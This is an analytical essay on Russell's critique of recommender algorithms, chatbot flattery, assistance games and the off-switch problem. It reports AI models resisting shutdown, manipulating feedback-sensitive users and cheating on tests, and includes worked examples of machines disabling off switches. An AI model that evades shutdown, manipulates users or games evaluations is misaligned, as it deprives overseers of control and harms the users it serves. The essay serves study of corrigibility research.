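Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reduced affective polarisation by reranking people's X feeds. For ten days, their browser extension pushed hostile partisan posts down the feed, which narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated the two parties by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

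*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. It tested five alternative algorithms, which changed feeds by, for example, promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. Taken together, these narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points and lowered an overall index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect of changing a whole platform might be larger.

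An effect of this size is real, but it is hard to see how it could lead to the end of NATO. The same gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades, so the trend began well before social media. Small average effects could still matter if they add up across billions of users, or if politicians and journalists change what they write to suit the algorithm. Experiments that alter the feeds of a few thousand people cannot detect that.

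### Do the algorithms profit from changing people?

The claim that extreme users are the easiest to predict has little direct support. The 2023 review by Stray and colleagues cites evidence that strong partisans engage more with the other side's content than moderates do. In one study, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to read the New York Times in the same month. They may have read it to disagree with it, and a person who reliably clicks on things that make him angry is still predictable. But in the YouTube experiments, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only about 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance.

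There is better evidence that ranking by engagement favours divisive material. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how individual tweets made them feel about each political side. Tweets picked by the engagement algorithm left them with a worse view of their opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. Both results fit the idea that people already respond to divisive posts and the algorithm gives them more, which is a simpler explanation than Russell's.

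Platforms may not be good at maximising engagement. In the six-month trial, the alternative algorithms reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit, as one would expect if the companies had tuned their feeds to hold attention. But they increased the time people spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day. If X had missed a simple re-ranking that kept people on the site longer, it seems unlikely that its algorithm had learned to profit from changing their politics.

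*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer than the attitude experiments to showing that a recommender can benefit from a change in its users. In a large randomised experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and their engagement stayed higher after it ended. But the campaign changed their behaviour first, and the algorithm then adapted to it. The paper also suggests that such campaigns can reveal tastes people already had, so Freitas-Groff's distinction applies here too.

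To test Russell's claim directly, researchers would need to assign people at random to two recommenders, one trained to get the next click and the other trained on engagement over months. They would then measure whether the second group's tastes changed more, whether those people became easier to predict, and whether the platform gained engagement as a result. The experiments on attitudes, including the six-month one, do not test this. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that tracked real YouTube users for many months and found no average rise in their consumption of radical content. This is evidence against a large effect, but the studies could not show what people would have watched without the recommendations.

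### Chatbots trained on approval

Outsiders have less need to guess at the objective when the system is a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Averaging the models' behaviour across all users could easily have hidden this.

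Real people respond to flattery too. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In their experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

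In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater.

This evidence supports Russell's general worry better than the evidence on feeds does, because it ties a known training signal to behaviour that people reward even though it leaves them worse off. It still does not show a chatbot changing people so that they will be easier to please later, since flattery appeals to a taste they already have.

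### Testing algorithms before release

Russell proposes that companies test such systems on people before releasing them, as drug companies must. He made the case with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg in Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). They imagined biochemistry students who make a cold remedy in a dormitory kitchen and sell it to billions of people, some of whom become politically radical. They wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would never allow this, yet companies release content algorithms in much the same way.

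Russell told Wiblin that social scientists could test a recommender by giving it to some groups and not to others, then checking whether its users became more extreme or more accepting of violence. A company whose product failed could not sell it until it had fixed the fault. Regulators would also have to explain what to fix, and he suggested starting with a simple rule against using reinforcement learning in content recommendation. He did not expect this to happen quickly, since drug regulation took about a hundred years to work properly and still failed to prevent the opioid crisis.

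AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) later described growing support for checking AI before it reaches the market.

The experiments on feeds suggest that the trials would have to be large. Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect their effect, so a few focus groups would miss it. The trials would also need people who had not already used the algorithm, given what happened on X when researchers turned the algorithm off. Companies change their algorithms constantly, so one test would not be enough. A ban on reinforcement learning would probably not have covered the X feed that changed people's opinions.

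What a trial measures matters as much as its size. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of its users before the full release, and those users seemed to like it.

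## Would a machine that is unsure what people want be safe?

Unlike a machine with a fixed objective, a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. But that reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, and it can vanish if the machine has drawn the wrong conclusions about people. Russell's proposal makes some failures less likely, but people would still need an off switch that works when the design is faulty.

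### The three principles

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles for designing machines, which Russell explained in the 80,000 Hours interview:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

The first principle covers more than it seems to. Russell thinks robots do not need Isaac Asimov's fictional law telling them to protect their own existence, because a machine that serves people will keep itself working whenever that helps them. He also said that people do not want to become helpless, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces. When Wiblin asked about animals, Russell replied that it makes no sense to build machines that care more about animals than we do.

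The second principle is where Russell breaks with the standard model, and he credits it with the safety benefits. The third relies on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers what goal would explain it. Russell's example was a man taking money out of a cash machine. If he steps back and does it all again, he may be trying to get round the withdrawal limit, but if somebody is filming him, he is probably an actor.

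An assistance game puts the principles into mathematical form. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on something that only the person knows, such as the design of the house she wants. Call this $\theta$. The machine starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ and updates it as it sees what she does. The two players together try to maximise

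$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the machine's actions, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The reward depends on what she wants, whether or not she approves of the result, so the machine gains nothing by fooling her. It does gain by asking her a question if the answer would change what it does.

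### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a very small assistance game to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the machine calculates that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she never makes mistakes, she will allow the action if it is good and block it otherwise, so letting her decide is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The machine therefore defers to her.

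Now suppose she makes the wrong decision one time in five. Letting her decide is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$$

which is still the best option. But if the machine's confidence that the action is good rises to 0.95, acting at once becomes better.

| Machine's confidence | Person's errors | Act at once | Switch off | Let her decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | −2 | 0 | 6 |
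| 0.60 | one in five | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | none | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | one in five | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never does worse by deferring to a person who never errs, because it learns from her decision and loses nothing by waiting for it. Deferring is strictly better if the machine gives some probability both to its action helping her and to its action harming her. If the person errs one time in five, the machine stops deferring once its confidence that the action would help passes about 0.89.

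"The Off-Switch Game" does not treat every failure to defer as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless to them. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

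### When the machine has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this kind of deference will not last, a problem he calls "fully updated deference". The machine defers because the person knows something it doesn't. But it could learn what she knows by questioning or watching her, and would then have no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

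The off-switch game can show the problem if the machine has a fourth option, which is to disable the switch, learn what the person wants in some other way, and act only if the action is good. This option is worth $6 - c$, where $c$ is the amount that learning this way reduces the payoff. If the person errs one time in five, letting her decide is worth 3.2, so the machine disables the switch whenever $c$ is below 2.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that their model is limited because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information.

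This may do no harm if the machine has learned correctly, since it will do what she wants, but it is dangerous if the machine has learned the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an article on the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's centre, describes a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paper clips and unsure only about the colour. That uncertainty does not make it safe. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, kills them and makes the paper clips red.

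*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake could have this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One time in ten, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the machine scores the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain which value applies, but both are higher than the safe action's, so nothing the person says can change its choice, and it ignores her order to shut down. The average result is a loss whatever orders she gives.

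Carey's objection differs from Yudkowsky's because Carey's machine goes wrong without learning anything. When he hard-coded the machine to obey the shutdown order, the person could get an average of 0.9. But when he made it possible for the faulty machine to avoid situations in which she could give the order, it avoided them. He concluded that obedience to a shutdown order should depend on as little as possible, ideally on one small piece of code that engineers have checked.

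Russell replied to Yudkowsky's objection in the 2022 article, arguing that a rule for learning preferences is real progress even if nobody can write the preferences down, just as a programmer can write a correct square-root algorithm without knowing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that a machine that learns the wrong preferences from its rule still won't let people correct it. Russell also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

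A defender of assistance games could add that the paper-clip machine fails because it ruled out people's true preferences from the start. If it had given every possibility some weight and learned properly from the evidence, it would refuse to shut down only when refusing was likely to be right. This is correct, but designers would still have to write a starting distribution that omits nothing important. Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is far beyond any real computer, so designers would have to take shortcuts and get all of them right. People want an off switch for cases where the designers got something wrong, and in those cases the machine's uncertainty may not help.

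### Does behaviour reveal preferences?

To learn from a person's decisions, the machine needs to know how often she makes mistakes. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident in a plan and she vetoes it. If it assumes that she errs one time in five, its confidence falls only to 83 per cent and the plan still looks worth about 4.8, so it would treat her veto as a mistake. If it assumes that she errs one time in a hundred, the same veto cuts its confidence to 16 per cent, and the plan looks worth about −15. The veto alone cannot show which assumption is right. Watching her longer helps only if the machine has another way to tell her mistakes from her wishes.

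Spizzirri (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Specification Trap*, a critique first posted in December 2025. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, conforming to other people or misunderstanding the choice. Spizzirri argues that more data about people's choices cannot show which of these is happening, because facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.

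Russell can partly avoid this, since he wants machines to satisfy preferences and told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that he doesn't believe in an objective moral truth. But he also said that what people do differs from what they prefer. For example, people are making the climate worse, although they don't want the Earth to become uninhabitable. His machines would therefore need some way to tell what people prefer from what they do.

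An assistance game also assumes that people have a consistent set of preferences for the machine to learn. People want different things at different times, and often want something without wanting its consequences. Spizzirri cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single reward function can represent those values completely.

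Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why this matters for the off switch. Someone forced to choose between two options she cannot compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The machine treats this inconsistency as error, and a higher estimated error rate gives it less reason to defer to her. In the example above, a machine with 95 per cent confidence stops deferring once it estimates her error rate at above about one in ten. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to tell the machine that they cannot compare the options.

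Benavoli and colleagues' paper, also from December 2025, is less hostile to Russell than Spizzirri's. They prove that, when people make mistakes, a machine will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about their preferences. But they argue that uncertainty is not enough, and that a shutdown order should take priority over any amount of success at the task. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

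Giving obedience absolute priority would remove the machine's incentive to disobey for the sake of better results. Designers would still have to specify what counts as evading shutdown, since Carey's machine evaded it without disobeying an order.

Preferences can also change while the machine is learning them. A machine could make people easier to satisfy by changing what they want, as Russell fears recommender algorithms do. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that asks for consent before acting, but has earned so much trust that users agree to things they would once have refused. He argues that any fixed account of human values will fail in this way as AI changes the world. An assistance game is less vulnerable than a fixed list of rules, because the machine keeps updating its estimate of what people want. But the machine's rule for interpreting behaviour stays fixed unless somebody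 changes it.

### Serving more than one person

The off-switch game involves only one person. In his introduction to the 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin says that if many people each have a machine that serves only its owner, those who care little about others have an advantage. Laws against antisocial behaviour would help, but a very capable machine could find loopholes, such as legal ways of jumping a queue.

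The alternative is a machine that gives everyone's welfare equal weight. It might leave its owner and go to help people in Somalia, who need it more. That might be good for the world, but few customers would buy such a machine. Russell's book leaves open how much weight each person's preferences should get. Someone has to decide that, so the problem is as much political as technical.

### Russell's own caveats

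Russell did not claim that the three principles guarantee safety. He told Wiblin that no theorem proves a system built on them would stay safe on vastly more powerful computers.

Russell thought one of the biggest loopholes was that the usual mathematics treats the machine's program as separate from the world it acts on. In reality the program runs on physical hardware, and the machine could ask a person to rewire it or replace a chip, thereby changing its own program in a way the theory does not cover. He compared this to computer security, where a code may be mathematically unbreakable but a spy can still bounce a laser off the window of the room where someone is typing.

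Russell also pointed out that standard AI builds on centuries of mathematics about goals, probability and reward, and that researchers would have to redo this mathematics for machines that are unsure of their objectives.

### How far has the method come?

When Wiblin asked whether anyone had built a useful system of this kind, Russell pointed to research on robots that work alongside people. He also gave the trivial example of an airline's website asking whether a customer prefers an aisle or a window seat.

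*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Russell, tested a much harder case. In a version of the building game Minecraft, an assistant helps a player build a house from a plan that only she can see, so it has to work out what she is building. The task had more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan. It trained with a simulated player based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

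With the simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

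This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while unsure of its objective, which was far from obvious in 2020. It is weaker evidence about safety. The player had one fixed plan, so the problems of inconsistent and conflicting preferences did not arise. The experiment also did not test whether the assistant would let her switch it off.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) looked more closely at whether a person can correct a machine's mistaken guess. In their example from July 2026, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

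Suppose the person wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. That move fits both shapes, so an ordinary robot learns little from it. If $b$ is the probability it first gave to her shape, the new probability is at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When $b$ is below one third, this is still under one half. The robot builds the wrong shape, and she cannot prevent it.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot also considers how the person would act to make her goal clear. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have signalled it by putting her block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. They proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person.

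However, the proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person. The method also checks every possible goal in turn, which would be impossible with the $10^{400}$ goals in the Minecraft game.

### Has everyone abandoned fixed objectives?

Russell predicted in the 80,000 Hours interview that within a few years everyone would claim to have agreed with him all along. He imagined them saying, "Whoever thought that machines should have a fixed objective?"

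Developers have partly adopted Russell's approach. In the usual method, as Laidlaw and colleagues described it in 2025, a language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The reward therefore comes from human behaviour, as Russell's third principle requires, but the model is then trained to maximise it, as in the standard model. Laidlaw and colleagues add that this method gives the model little reason to stay uncertain or ask questions, and that it rewards deception when the judges can be fooled.

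They suggest training language models with assistance games instead. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This training would reward asking useful questions, but the judge's score would be an imperfect measure of what people want.

OpenAI's stated aims are now closer to Russell's than its training methods appear to be. In October 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models should serve what people value, and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of this. Treating an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, rather than as the objective itself, is very close to what Russell proposed. But OpenAI also sets firm limits that models are not supposed to reconsider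 based on what a user wants.

Russell was therefore right about how the field's language would change, though wrong if he expected the engineering to change as quickly. The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but a model can describe that behaviour correctly even when its training rewards something else, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's tests.
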